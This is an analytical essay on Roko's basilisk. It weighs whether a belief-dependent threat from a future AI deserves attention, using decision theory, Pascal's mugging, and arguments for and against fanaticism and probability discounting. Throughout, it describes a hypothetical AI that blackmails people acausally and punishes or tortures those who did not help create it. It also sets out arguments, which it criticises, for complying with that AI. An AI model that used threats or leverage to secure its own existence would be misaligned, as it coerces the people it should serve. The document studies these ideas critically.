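# Whether it is rational to take seriously an AI threat that depends on what other people believe

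## Threats that become likelier when people believe them

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people for not helping to create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. It was later named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because according to Roko's argument, just hearing about the AI puts a person in danger.

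A belief-dependent threat is one whose probability rises or falls with the number of people who believe it and act on that belief. Most things people fear do not become likelier because people fear them. Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who knew of it and did not help build it, is an exception. If nobody took the idea seriously, nobody would build such an AI out of fear, and if one were built anyway, its threat would have frightened nobody beforehand.

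### What Roko argued

The AI in Roko's post was a benevolent one of the kind many LessWrong readers were hoping for. It was a single superintelligent system, or "singleton", with goals drawn from what Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want after much more reflection and moral progress. Such an AI would prevent an enormous amount of suffering, so every day of delay would do harm. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site hostile to LessWrong, puts that harm at more than 150,000 deaths a day.

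So the AI would have a reason to want to exist sooner. It cannot change what its builders did before it existed. But if they had expected it to punish them for holding back, they might have given more, making the good outcome more likely. Roko's "ominous possibility" was that the AI might for this reason have committed in advance to punishing people who held back.

Roko said the AI would punish potential donors who knew about existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. People who had never thought about these risks would live in a world of plenty, while a good part of those who had worked on the problem, "say, the least generous half", would live in something like hell. He added that the AI would especially target people who had thought about this very argument, since they had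 the best chance of working out what the AI would do, and a threat can only influence people who foresee it.

According to RationalWiki, the AI might simulate donors who died before it arrived, first to predict how they would behave and then to punish the simulation. That would frighten only people who believe a sufficiently exact copy of them would be them, a view Yudkowsky held and many people do not. If the AI arrives within the donor's lifetime, the threat doesn't require a simulation.

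Roko concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated values, not that everyone should start donating. He thought the punishment would be unjust, though "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He also suggested that worried donors could protect themselves by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to give any winnings to the cause. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, some version of the buyer wins and donates the money, and Roko thought this would count as keeping one's side of the bargain.

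RationalWiki presents the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager that pushes people towards funding AI work. LessWrong replies that the wiki's editors misread an attack on Yudkowsky's programme as an advertisement for it. LessWrong has the stronger case, because RationalWiki's own article quotes Roko asking for a change of design, to an AI that "can't use negative incentives" on the people trying to reduce the risk. The confusion is understandable, since a reader can conclude either "so I had better help" or "so nobody should build it" from the conditional "If this AI comes to exist, it will punish those who did not help". Roko drew the second conclusion, but the version that became famous draws the first, and that is the version that puts pressure on readers to help.

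### Two ways belief could make the threat real

People who fear the AI may give money or labour to help build it. Through ordinary cause and effect, the project then moves faster and the AI becomes more likely to exist. Roko had this in mind when he wrote that a reader might take the possibility of punishment into account and give even more.

However, the effect of belief depends on what the believers do. Roko believed the danger was real and advised against building that kind of AI. If everyone persuaded by his post had followed his advice, belief would have made the threat less likely, which is why the definition above includes "rises or falls".

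Belief could also give the AI its reason to threaten. Extortion is only worth attempting on somebody who might pay. Roko saw this too: immediately after suggesting that a worried reader could give more, he remarked that a reader who thinks like that makes the AI even more likely to want to punish him. Yudkowsky's furious reply, which he posted shortly before he deleted the whole discussion, rested on the same thought. In his view the one thing that could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through on blackmail was a person thinking in sufficient detail about whether it would. (He also doubted that anyone knew the sufficient detail, himself included.)

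People who discuss the basilisk often treat building the AI and being blackmailed by it as one problem, but the two require very different things. Building an AI takes a lot of people and money, so one more frightened reader adds next to nothing. Blackmail, if it works, can work on a single person whose surrender the AI can foresee, even if nobody else has heard of the idea. The two also require different kinds of belief. A vague dread is enough to make somebody donate money, but it is not obviously enough to give a machine that does not yet exist a reason to do anything.

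People who believe an asteroid is on course for the Earth may try to deflect it, but their belief alone does not change its path. An astronomer can therefore estimate the chance of impact first, and governments can then decide what to do about it. The basilisk's likelihood depends partly on what people decide to do about it, so nobody can finish estimating it before those decisions are made.

### How a threat could reach backwards

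The blackmail is odd because by the time the AI exists, potential donors have already either given or not, and no punishment can change that. Whether the AI could still have a reason to punish depends on what counts as a good reason for acting, which is the subject of decision theory.

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In LessWrong's version, both get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always pays more, because it earns $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. So two players who reason this way get $1 each when they could have had $10 each.

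Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. You will both make the same move, and you both know it, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it causes, still recommends defecting, because your move doesn't cause your copy's move and defecting pays more whatever your copy does. Logical decision theories, such as Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, recommend cooperating. On these theories, you choose as if you were settling the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, which here means in both you and your copy.

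In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, Leslie (1991) imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror. He puts out a hand and touches flesh. The universe is symmetrical, and on the other side stands a perfect double who moves exactly as he does. Leslie suggests that he may therefore have twice the power he thought he had. Caspar Oesterheld describes a weaker form of the idea, which Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality. Some decision theorists argue that if your opponent is merely similar enough to you, your cooperating makes it more likely that he cooperates as well.

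Roko extended this across time and turned it from cooperation into extortion. LessWrong explains the step with two agents, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will exist later. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read the program. If she is certain that Bob will one day exist, she knows how he will respond to her choice, and this seems to force her to pay, even though Bob does not exist yet and has done nothing to her.

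The threat fails if Bob follows causal decision theory. He would see that Alice has already made her choice and that punishing her would waste resources. Alice, reading his code, would predict this and keep her money. The outcome is less clear if Bob follows a logical decision theory. Alice's accurate picture of Bob is in effect a copy of him running in her head, so his choice and hers are linked in the same way as the choices of the two copies, and he may have a reason to be the sort of agent who punishes. A supposed threat of this kind, which works without causal contact because each side can predict the other, is called acausal extortion.

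Alice meets two very demanding conditions. She has Bob's source code, and she is certain that he will exist. A person who has read about the basilisk on the internet meets neither, and most LessWrong commenters at the time did not think such an AI would carry out the punishment anyway. The argument from donations does not depend on any of this, because fear can raise money for an AI project whichever decision theory is correct.

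### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

Suppose that somebody believes the chance of punishment is tiny but not zero. Is that a reason to help?

The usual tool for such questions is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an unlocked $500 bicycle has a 1 in 50 chance of being stolen this year, leaving it unlocked has an expected cost of $500 divided by 50, or $10. A lock that is sure to stop the thief is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than $10.

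The basilisk fits the same template. Suppose the AI has a probability *p* of coming to exist and, if it exists, a probability *f* of punishing people who didn't help. If the penalty has size *P*, the expected penalty for not helping is *p* × *f* × *P*. If helping guarantees safety, which is a generous assumption, then a person who maximises expected value and cares only about their own welfare will help whenever *p* × *f* × *P* is greater than *c*, the sacrifice that helping requires. A large enough penalty will therefore lead this person to help, however small the two probabilities are.

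Blaise Pascal used this pattern of reasoning in the seventeenth century. He argued that a person who cannot tell whether God exists should live as a believer, because a believer gains eternal happiness if God exists and gives up only some finite pleasures if not. Any probability of God's existence above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, outweighs every finite cost.

Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named, raises the same problem with finite stakes. In Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. 3^^^^3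 is so much larger that no comparison conveys the difference.

Yudkowsky argues that the stake in such a threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks, so calling the story absurdly improbable does not settle the matter. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, bases a hypothesis's starting probability on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit of program halves the probability. A story about wizards from outside the Matrix takes a long program, so its probability is minute. But the number 3^^^^3 takes a very short one, so a few more bits of description can add an unimaginably larger number of victims. Yudkowsky gives the example of a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible has letters, then a 1. Multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

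Eliezer Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay the mugger. He wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than hand over the five dollars. It bothered him that he could not say which rule he was using when he refused, and that an AI built to follow expected-utility calculations would have no such instinct to refuse, so a joker could take control of it with a sentence.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun and proposes a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will pay him back double its contents. Pascal refuses, and he also refuses an offer of ten times the contents. The mugger then gets him to admit a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will keep his word, and offers 2,000 times the contents. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal reasonably answers that the man is much less likely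 to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100. So far this protects him, because he finds the promise less credible as it grows.

The mugger then changes his approach and claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with the power to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives that 1 chance in a quadrillion. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Because Pascal names this probability before hearing the offer, the mugger can choose a reward large enough to outweigh it. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, which Bostrom calls 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Multiplied by 1 in 10 quadrillion, that comes to 100 Utils, or 99 after subtracting the wallet. Pascal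 objects that he has doubts about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Bostrom deliberately makes his victim, Pascal, count two happy days as exactly twice as good as one, with no upper limit. Pascal is also not averse to risk and cares no less about the future than about the present. Without those commitments, he might have kept his wallet. Objecting to infinities would not have helped him, and the EA Forum's entry on the mugging accordingly treats the problem as separate from all the known paradoxes of the infinite.

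Bostrom's mugger makes a promise, whereas Yudkowsky's made a threat. Yudkowsky also switched to a promise in his later post *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where the stranger offers to save 3^^^^3 people for the same five dollars. The switch doesn't affect the multiplication, but it may matter a lot to someone who worries that giving in to threats encourages more of them.

### Where the comparison may break down

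Roko's basilisk and Pascal's mugging both combine a small probability with a vast harm, and in both cases maximizing expected value seems to require a sensible person to do something foolish. They naturally seem to be the same puzzle, so that any solution to the mugging would also solve the basilisk.

The power of Pascal's mugger does not depend on how many people believe him. If a million Parisians handed over their wallets, he would be no more likely to come from the Seventh Dimension or to have magical powers. Belief affects only how often people make the demand, since a mugger may find more victims in a city of believers, and anyone known for paying can expect to meet more muggers.

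The AI's existence, on the other hand, does depend on what people do. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that helping takes one day of a person's life, that the penalty is as bad as losing a billion days, and that the AI, if it exists, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of punishing. When hardly anybody believes in the AI, the chance that it will exist might be 1 in a billion. The expected loss from not helping is then a thousandth of a day, about a minute and a half, and a reasonable person forgets about it. Now suppose that the belief spreads, believers give the project a lot of money, and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. The penalty and the AI's character are the same, but the expected loss is now 1,000 days because of what other people believe and do.

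On these numbers, the person who ignores the threat is right in the first world and, if expected value is the correct guide, wrong in the second. Pascal's situation doesn't change in this way, because the probability he faces is fixed. He has to decide whether to let such a ridiculously small probability govern his conduct at all. A person facing the basilisk may have to decide that too, but also has to ask where the probability comes from and whether his own decision helps sustain it.

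It is also not settled that the probability is ridiculously small. Pascal's figure was 1 in 10 quadrillion. Some months after his post, Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas behind it, and he put the chance of the harm at "More like 1/500 type numbers", as quoted by RationalWiki. He gave no calculation, and there is little reason to trust the figure. Still, a person who really believes in a 1 in 500 chance of something terrible is not in Pascal's position. People buy insurance against less likely things, and such a person needs a better estimate of the risk rather than a new theory of tiny probabilities.

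## The case for acting on the threat

The simplest argument for helping to build the AI is that helping is a form of insurance. What a person gives up to help is the premium, and the punishment is the loss it protects against. Seel (2025) makes this argument on his blog, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk*, for a person who cares only about their own welfare.

Seel begins by removing the influence backwards in time that makes the basilisk sound paradoxical. His AI, which exists in 2040, say, searches extensive historical records to find out who supported its creation, and punishes everyone else who could have helped. He thinks it wouldn't need strange motives to do this. Engineers already design military systems with self-preservation in mind, and an AI whose main goal included its own survival could well come to reward its supporters and penalise those who opposed or neglected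 it.

### The price of safety

Seel's model has four quantities: the probability *p* that the AI comes to exist, the cost *c* of helping, the reward *R* that helpers receive, and the punishment *P* for everyone else.

| | The AI comes to exist | It never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Help | *R* − *c* | −*c* |
| Don't help | −*P* | 0 |

The expected value of helping is *p*(*R* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(−*c*), which simplifies to *pR* − *c*, because the helper pays the cost either way. The expected value of not helping is −*pP*. So helping is better when *pR* − *c* > −*pP*, and rearranging this gives

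*p*(*R* + *P*) > *c*.

Suppose *c* is 1, for one day's work, and *R* + *P* is 1,000,000 days. At a chance of one in a million, a person who helps gains one day on average, which equals the day given up, so any higher chance makes helping worthwhile. At 1 in 100,000, the average gain is ten days. At 1 in 10 million, it is only a tenth of a day, which is too little, but someone who imagines a punishment a hundred times worse will find even that chance sufficient.

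(Seel describes *R* as "Reward (or safety!)", which invites a mistake. The table already charges *P* to people who don't help, so a helper who merely escapes punishment has an *R* of zero. Counting the escape as a reward too would count it twice. But that would at most double the stake, which hardly matters to an argument that runs on millions.)

Seel also claims that belief raises *p*, since believers help to build the AI. With the numbers above, a selfish person who puts the chance at 1 in 10 million does nothing. If some less careful believers raise the chance to 1 in 500,000, the same person expects to save two days by giving up one, and so joins in.

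The algebra is correct, but it uses the same *p* whether or not the person helps. That is reasonable for one person, whose day of work hardly affects whether the AI exists, but not for everyone together, as Seel's own remark about belief implies. A person can use the inequality to choose a response to what others are doing, but it doesn't determine what they will do. It may favor helping if everyone else helps and not helping if no one else does.

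The model also leaves out the probability *f* that the AI, once built, hands out its rewards and punishments. If *f* is 1 in 1,000 and the stake is still a million days, acting on the threat is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of existing is better than 1 in 1,000, rather than 1 in a million. Seel gives some reason to think an AI might want to punish people, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

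Finally, the table includes only the helper's own welfare. Seel himself points out that his argument requires people to be "remarkably selfish" and to ignore the enormous harm the AI would do to others, and he ends by asking whether people are really like that.

### Why the basilisk might not be a mugging

An obvious reply to Seel is that the argument is another Pascal's mugging. However small a chance a sceptic gives the threat, somebody can imagine a *P* large enough to outweigh it. In April 2026 the LessWrong user Horosphere tried to block that reply in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*. Horosphere considers Roko's benevolent AI unlikely to exist and replaces it with a superintelligence that has some simple goal it can pursue only if it exists. This AI would punish for the same reason as Roko's. It might scan the internet for people who had considered the argument and defied it, or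 simulate minds like theirs and torture the simulations.

Horosphere accepts that people can dismiss the mugger. His story is so unconstrained that for every terrible result of refusing him there seems to be an equally plausible wonderful one, and the two cancel out. But Horosphere considers the basilisk a much narrower hypothesis. It would exist in the same physical universe as the person thinking about it, and would originate on the same planet within a few decades. It would also be connected to the people it threatens causally as well as logically.

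Dismissing the ideas of a superintelligence and the Seventh Dimension as equally absurd overlooks real differences between them. For example, people can study whether anyone is likely to build a superintelligence in the next few decades, but they have no way to study the Seventh Dimension.

However, a powerful AI of some kind is more likely to exist if it only has to appear on this planet and soon, but the argument needs one that punishes people for not having helped it. A superintelligence could appear ten years from now and take no interest in who gave money to whom. What people do now may affect whether the AI exists, and it would be able to punish those who are still alive, but commenters on Roko's original post doubted that it would have a reason to.

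Horosphere also argues that the burden of proof falls on those who say the torture won't happen, because torture weighs enormously more in Horosphere's values than any comparable good. LessWrong users agree that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans, but they disagree about why, and Horosphere finds none of their objections decisive. If you gave the basilisk a 0.1% chance, ignored it, and then found yourself under torture, Horosphere says you would probably think "that you hadn't fully comprehended the risk." Somebody who has already thought about the basilisk in depth cannot undo that, so Horosphere concludes that a rational person in this position would have "chosen to accelerate AI progress" as the one remaining way to make the punishment less severe.

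That last argument would justify guarding against any rare disaster, since anyone who suffers one wishes afterwards that they had. Someone struck by lightning on the way to the shops wishes they had stayed at home, but that doesn't mean going was a mistake. The regret shows only how bad the outcome is, which everybody already knew.

The lack of an agreed refutation is also weaker evidence for the threat than it looks. Suppose there were five independent objections to the basilisk, each with an 80% chance of being fatal. None would be conclusive, and people could argue forever about which was right, but the chance that all five fail would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Real objections overlap, so the true figure would be higher. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, LessWrong's moderators describe new users who respond to each explanation of why they needn't worry with an edge case it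 didn't address. Because there will always be another edge case, a person who waits for them to run out will go on worrying.

A chance of 1 in 3,000 is still more than enough to satisfy Seel's inequality, and Horosphere's conclusion relies on this. Horosphere denies that the basilisk is like the mugging, on the grounds that it is a more definite and local possibility, but ends the post by claiming that, for a person under torture, "nothing matters more than avoiding sufficiently painful torture". If that settles the matter however small the chance, it no longer matters whether the AI comes from this planet or from outside the Matrix, and the argument is like the mugging after all.

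Other LessWrong users did not receive the post well. One commenter had trouble following it and thought it was about arguments rather than reality. Another objected that extreme suffering has to be likely enough, as well as bad enough, to outweigh everything else. This commenter suggested writing out, at least in rough code, an agent that reasons its way into being blackmailed, and then checking each step. Horosphere replied that a very powerful counterargument would be enough, even without a proof. Horosphere had not worked through the argument for specified possible worlds, both because no single world would settle the question and because "I don't want to become more deeply entangled." This fear is understandable, but it prevents the step-by-step inspection that the argument most needs.

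### How a small chance can outweigh a sure thing

If the chance of punishment is very small, the case for acting on the threat depends on fanaticism, the view that any probability of a good or bad outcome, however tiny, can outweigh a modest outcome that is certain, if the first is large enough. The arguments for fanaticism are surprisingly good, and they don't simply assume that people should maximise expected value.

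Beckstead and Thomas (2023) begin *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with you on your deathbed. God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, and otherwise nothing. This seems an excellent trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by 0.1%.

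After 13,809 trades the chance has fallen below one in a million. The devil works quickly, and within the hour you have made 50,000 trades. You now hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years, with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21 of getting them, and you predictably die that night.

Every trade looked like an improvement, and the whole series looks like a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to accept one of three unattractive consequences:

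- It is *reckless* if it recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a big enough gain. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- It is *timid* if at some point it permits turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is *non-transitive* if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

There is no fourth option. If the theory is not timid, the devil can always find a payoff large enough to make up for the next small drop in probability, so each ticket can be better than the one before. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must then be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

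*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020, published in *Ethics* in 2022) uses a similar sequence of options, with lives instead of years. It starts with one life saved for certain. The next option is 10^10 lives with probability 0.999999, and the one after that is 10^(10^10) lives with probability 0.999999². The argument relies on transitivity and a principle that Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs. Roughly, there is some slight reduction in probability that a large enough increase in value can always make up for. He admits that a critic could reject this principle, and that doing so may seem a minor concession for avoiding fanaticism.

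The critic's position then has other troubling implications. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose an engineer can alter the mechanism so that, if the winning ticket comes up, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. That is surely better. A second change raises the success figure to 100,000 and lowers the failure figure to 998. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism saves 10^1003 lives when it works and nobody when it fails. Each change multiplied the number saved on success by ten and reduced the number saved on failure by at most one. But the overall chance of saving anybody has fallen from 0.1 to 0.099, and a timid theory could imply that no number of lives makes up for that.

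Timidity also makes choices depend on unrelated facts. If there is an upper limit on how much value the world can contain, an action's importance depends on how close the world already is to that limit. Relieving the poverty of hundreds of millions of people might add almost no value, just because life went very well in a distant galaxy long ago. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to know what happened in ancient Egypt before they can rank their options.

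The feeling that fanaticism is absurd may also be weak evidence against it. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people handled small probabilities very badly. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people instinctively treat 1% as zero, their strong instinct that the chance of the basilisk is practically zero is poor evidence that they should ignore it.

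Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism while keeping three plausible principles: preferences don't run in circles, a minimal dominance principle holds, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He acknowledges that turning this into a positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism takes more contentious premises.

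Most of these examples concern benefits, whereas the basilisk threatens a harm, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that the same trilemma arises for harms. Imagine that the devil's tickets are prison sentences in hell. One year for certain is bad, ten years with probability 0.999 seems worse, and so on. A person who accepts every step should prefer a certain year of suffering to a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of suffering for 10^50,000 years. Complying with the basilisk is the same kind of trade, a definite sacrifice now to avoid a minute chance of something vastly worse, so this argument is the best philosophical support for compliance. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that there is any limit to how bad things can get, since a year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when many others came before it.

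### From fanaticism to the basilisk

None of these philosophers defends the basilisk. Wilkinson's risky option is a donation to speculative research that might allow a vast number of good lives, not a payment to a blackmailer. Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse recklessness. They argue that it conflicts with very plausible dominance principles and leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs, and they present the trilemma as a paradox because all three options are bad.

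Even if fanaticism is true, it doesn't follow that anyone should help the AI. Fanaticism implies that for each probability, some stake is large enough to outweigh a given sacrifice, but someone still has to show that the actual stake is that large. Horosphere imagines torture lasting for millennia. Suppose it lasts a thousand years, about 365,000 days, and that each of those days is as bad as losing 1,000 ordinary ones. The penalty is then 365 million days. If the chance of this punishment is one in a million, Seel's inequality justifies up to 365 days of work to escape it. A 10,000-day career would need a chance greater than about 1 in 36,500. These figures are invented, but for any finite penalty, showing that punishment is possible isn't enough, because the amount of work justified depends on how probable it is.

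A person can always reply by imagining a worse penalty. But at that point they are doing the mugger's work for him.

Wilkinson's argument also does not match Seel's, because Wilkinson defends fanaticism for moral choices, where what matters is how well the world goes. He considers the philosopher Bradley Monton's objection that people live only once and make a limited number of decisions. The usual practical argument for maximising expected value is that gains and losses average out over enough repetitions, but one lifetime is far too short for that to happen with a bet that has a one in a trillion chance of paying off. Wilkinson grants that this looks like a good reason for people to reject fanatical verdicts when considering only their own lives. He thinks the objection is weaker in ethics, because so many agents are making choices that long shots will eventually pay off for somebody.

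Seel's helper is considering only their own life, so the argument for compliance applies a principle from ethics to self-interest, where the principle's most capable defender is least confident of it. The helper could perhaps make a moral case instead, but that case would have to count what the AI would do to everybody else, and helping would then start to look monstrous.

This doesn't settle the matter completely, because the devil's tickets are about one person's own future, and a selfish person who wants transitive preferences still has to choose between timidity and recklessness. They might refuse to choose. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, replies to Beckstead and Thomas that people may use formal decision theory when it helps and set it aside when it leads to paradox, without being irrational. Humans managed without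 it for most of their history. Someone who takes this view can decline to help the AI without first solving the trilemma. But they need to explain when to set the theory aside, since doing so whenever they dislike the answer would also excuse ignoring real dangers.

### When there is no expected value

Enormous stakes can also break the sum itself. Decision theorists illustrate this with the Pasadena game, in which somebody tosses a coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, the player gains 2. On the second toss the player loses 2, on the third they gain 8/3, and the gains and losses go on alternating and growing. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

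1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added up in this order, the terms approach about 0.69. But the gains alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 and so on) add up to more than any finite number, and so do the losses. A person can therefore make the series approach any total by taking more of the gains or more of the losses early. No order of the outcomes is the correct one, so the game has no expected value, and neither does any prospect that includes even a tiny chance of playing it.

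Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that everybody may be in this situation. He gives little weight to the bare possibility of a Pasadena game, because people may know that nobody will ever play one. His better argument is a model of the distant future in which civilisation spreads into isolated clusters. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and as they multiply, a single calamity becomes less likely to end them all. Life in the clusters might on average be good or bad. In this model, the probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad futures shrink too slowly for the future to have an expected value. If there is any chance that the model is right, and moral value is an impartial sum over all lives, then by expected value alone no option is ever better than another, or even equal to it.

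Seel's inequality avoids this problem as long as *R* and *P* are fixed finite numbers for one person. The problem arises when someone keeps imagining ever worse punishments. Suppose a worrier gives a penalty of 2 days a chance of 1 in 2 million, a penalty of 4 days a chance of 1 in 4 million, a penalty of 8 days a chance of 1 in 8 million, and so on without end. The total chance of any punishment is only one in a million, but each of the infinitely many penalties adds a millionth of a day to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite. If the worrier also allows for a similar series of rewards for *not* helping, perhaps from a rival AI, the expected value of not helping becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the calculation no longer gives a reason to obey.

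Even if the expected values are undefined, the worrier cannot yet dismiss the basilisk. Wilkinson thinks people should still compare options in such cases. Saving a child's life today must be better than doing nothing if the far future is equally uncertain either way, and he argues that a suitably extended version of expected value theory can show this and rank much harder cases. Such a theory might also rank helping the AI against not helping it, but the result would depend on the probabilities of punishment and reward, which nobody knows.

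He also discusses a different repair, though he doesn't think it necessary. Each additional unit of good or harm counts for less than the one before, which reduces the weight of extreme outcomes. A simple way to do this is to take square roots. In Seel's example, if there is no reward, a day's work helping still counts as a loss of 1, but a penalty of 1,000,000 counts as only 1,000. The chance of punishment needed to justify the work rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000.

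## The case for ignoring very small probabilities

Most people who hear about the basilisk dismiss it as too unlikely to bother with, without calculating an expected value. Some decision theorists consider this rational. They think a person can leave a small enough probability out of the calculation, however much is at stake. Philosophers call this discounting. It is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because at the cut-off no prize is large enough to make up for a further tiny drop in probability.

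### Treating a tiny chance as zero

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in a 1714 letter about a gambling puzzle now known as the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first possibility adds 1/2 × $2 = $1 to the expected value, the second adds 1/4 × $4 = $1, and every later one adds another dollar, so the total is infinite. A person who maximises expected value would give up everything they own for a single game, although three games in four pay $4 or less. Bernoulli's answer was that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (quoted in Kosonen, 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*).

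The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000. That was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, and reasonable men of 56 don't spend the day worrying about it. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. He took the chance that a man of 47 would die within 24 hours, subtracted the chance for a man of 37, and thought that nobody would worry about the difference. The chance that the St. Petersburg game ends on exactly the fourteenth toss is 1 in 16,384, which is below Buffon's threshold, so that outcome and all later ones can be ignored. The remaining thirteen outcomes each contribute a dollar, so the game is worth about $13.

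The modern defence comes from Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). One of its examples, retold in Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022), replaces the dollars with days of life. You have 1,000 days left and may stake 999 of them on a game that stops after 999 tosses. The expected winnings are 999 days, so an expected-value maximiser has no objection to playing, but seven times out of eight you will finish with fewer than ten days to live. Monton concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. According to Kosonen, the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith made the weaker claim in 2014 that a rational person may do this but doesn't have to. Giving the mugger your wallet is therefore a mistake on Monton's view, while on Smith's you can rationally pay or refuse.

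Discounting small probabilities lets Pascal refuse Bostrom's mugger. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. That is a trillion times smaller than Buffon's threshold, so Pascal sets it to zero and redistributes the probability among the remaining outcomes, in all of which he loses his wallet. Raising the offer doesn't help the mugger, because Pascal multiplies any offer by zero.

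Kosonen calls this simplest version Naive Discounting, and it goes wrong when something is free. Imagine that somebody offers you a free lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of a fortune. With Buffon's threshold, having the ticket is no better than not having it. Lexical Discounting repairs this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties. You then accept the free ticket but still keep your wallet from the mugger, because losing a wallet is not a tie. (A lexical discounter might say a few polite words about the basilisk, just in case, but would not give it a day's work.)

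### Where to put the threshold

Any particular threshold looks arbitrary. The EA Forum's entry on the mugging points out that a critic can always ask why it isn't ten times higher or lower. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, and thinks that different people may reasonably choose different thresholds. Pascal's own figure of 1 in 10 quadrillion is only five times smaller than Monton's threshold. If Pascal had said 1 in a quadrillion, the threshold would not have allowed him to dismiss the mugger.

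Kosonen adds that wherever the threshold is, someone who puts no upper limit on value must still make fanatical choices just above it. They would have to prefer a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize to any finite good for certain, which hardly seems more sensible than making the same choice at slightly longer odds. She suggests that a vague threshold might make this somewhat less troubling. Many useful distinctions are vague, such as the one between bald and not bald. But Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times higher than Monton's, which is too large a difference to put down to vagueness.

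Discounters also stop caring how bad an ignored outcome is. Barrington imagines a car with a device that sets off all the world's nuclear warheads if the driver hits somebody. The chance of hitting somebody on the way to work is presumably small enough to ignore. If so, a discounter is as willing to drive this car as a normal one. Breaking ties by expected value would make the discounter choose the normal car if the two were otherwise equal, but the discounter would still take the nuclear car if it had slightly more comfortable seats.

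### Cutting a risk into pieces

Whether a risk is below the threshold can depend on how somebody describes it. The EA Forum's entry gives the example of a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe in the next century, which is the same risk as roughly 1 in 5 billion per minute. A person with Buffon's threshold would worry about the risk if it were stated per century but ignore it if it were stated per minute.

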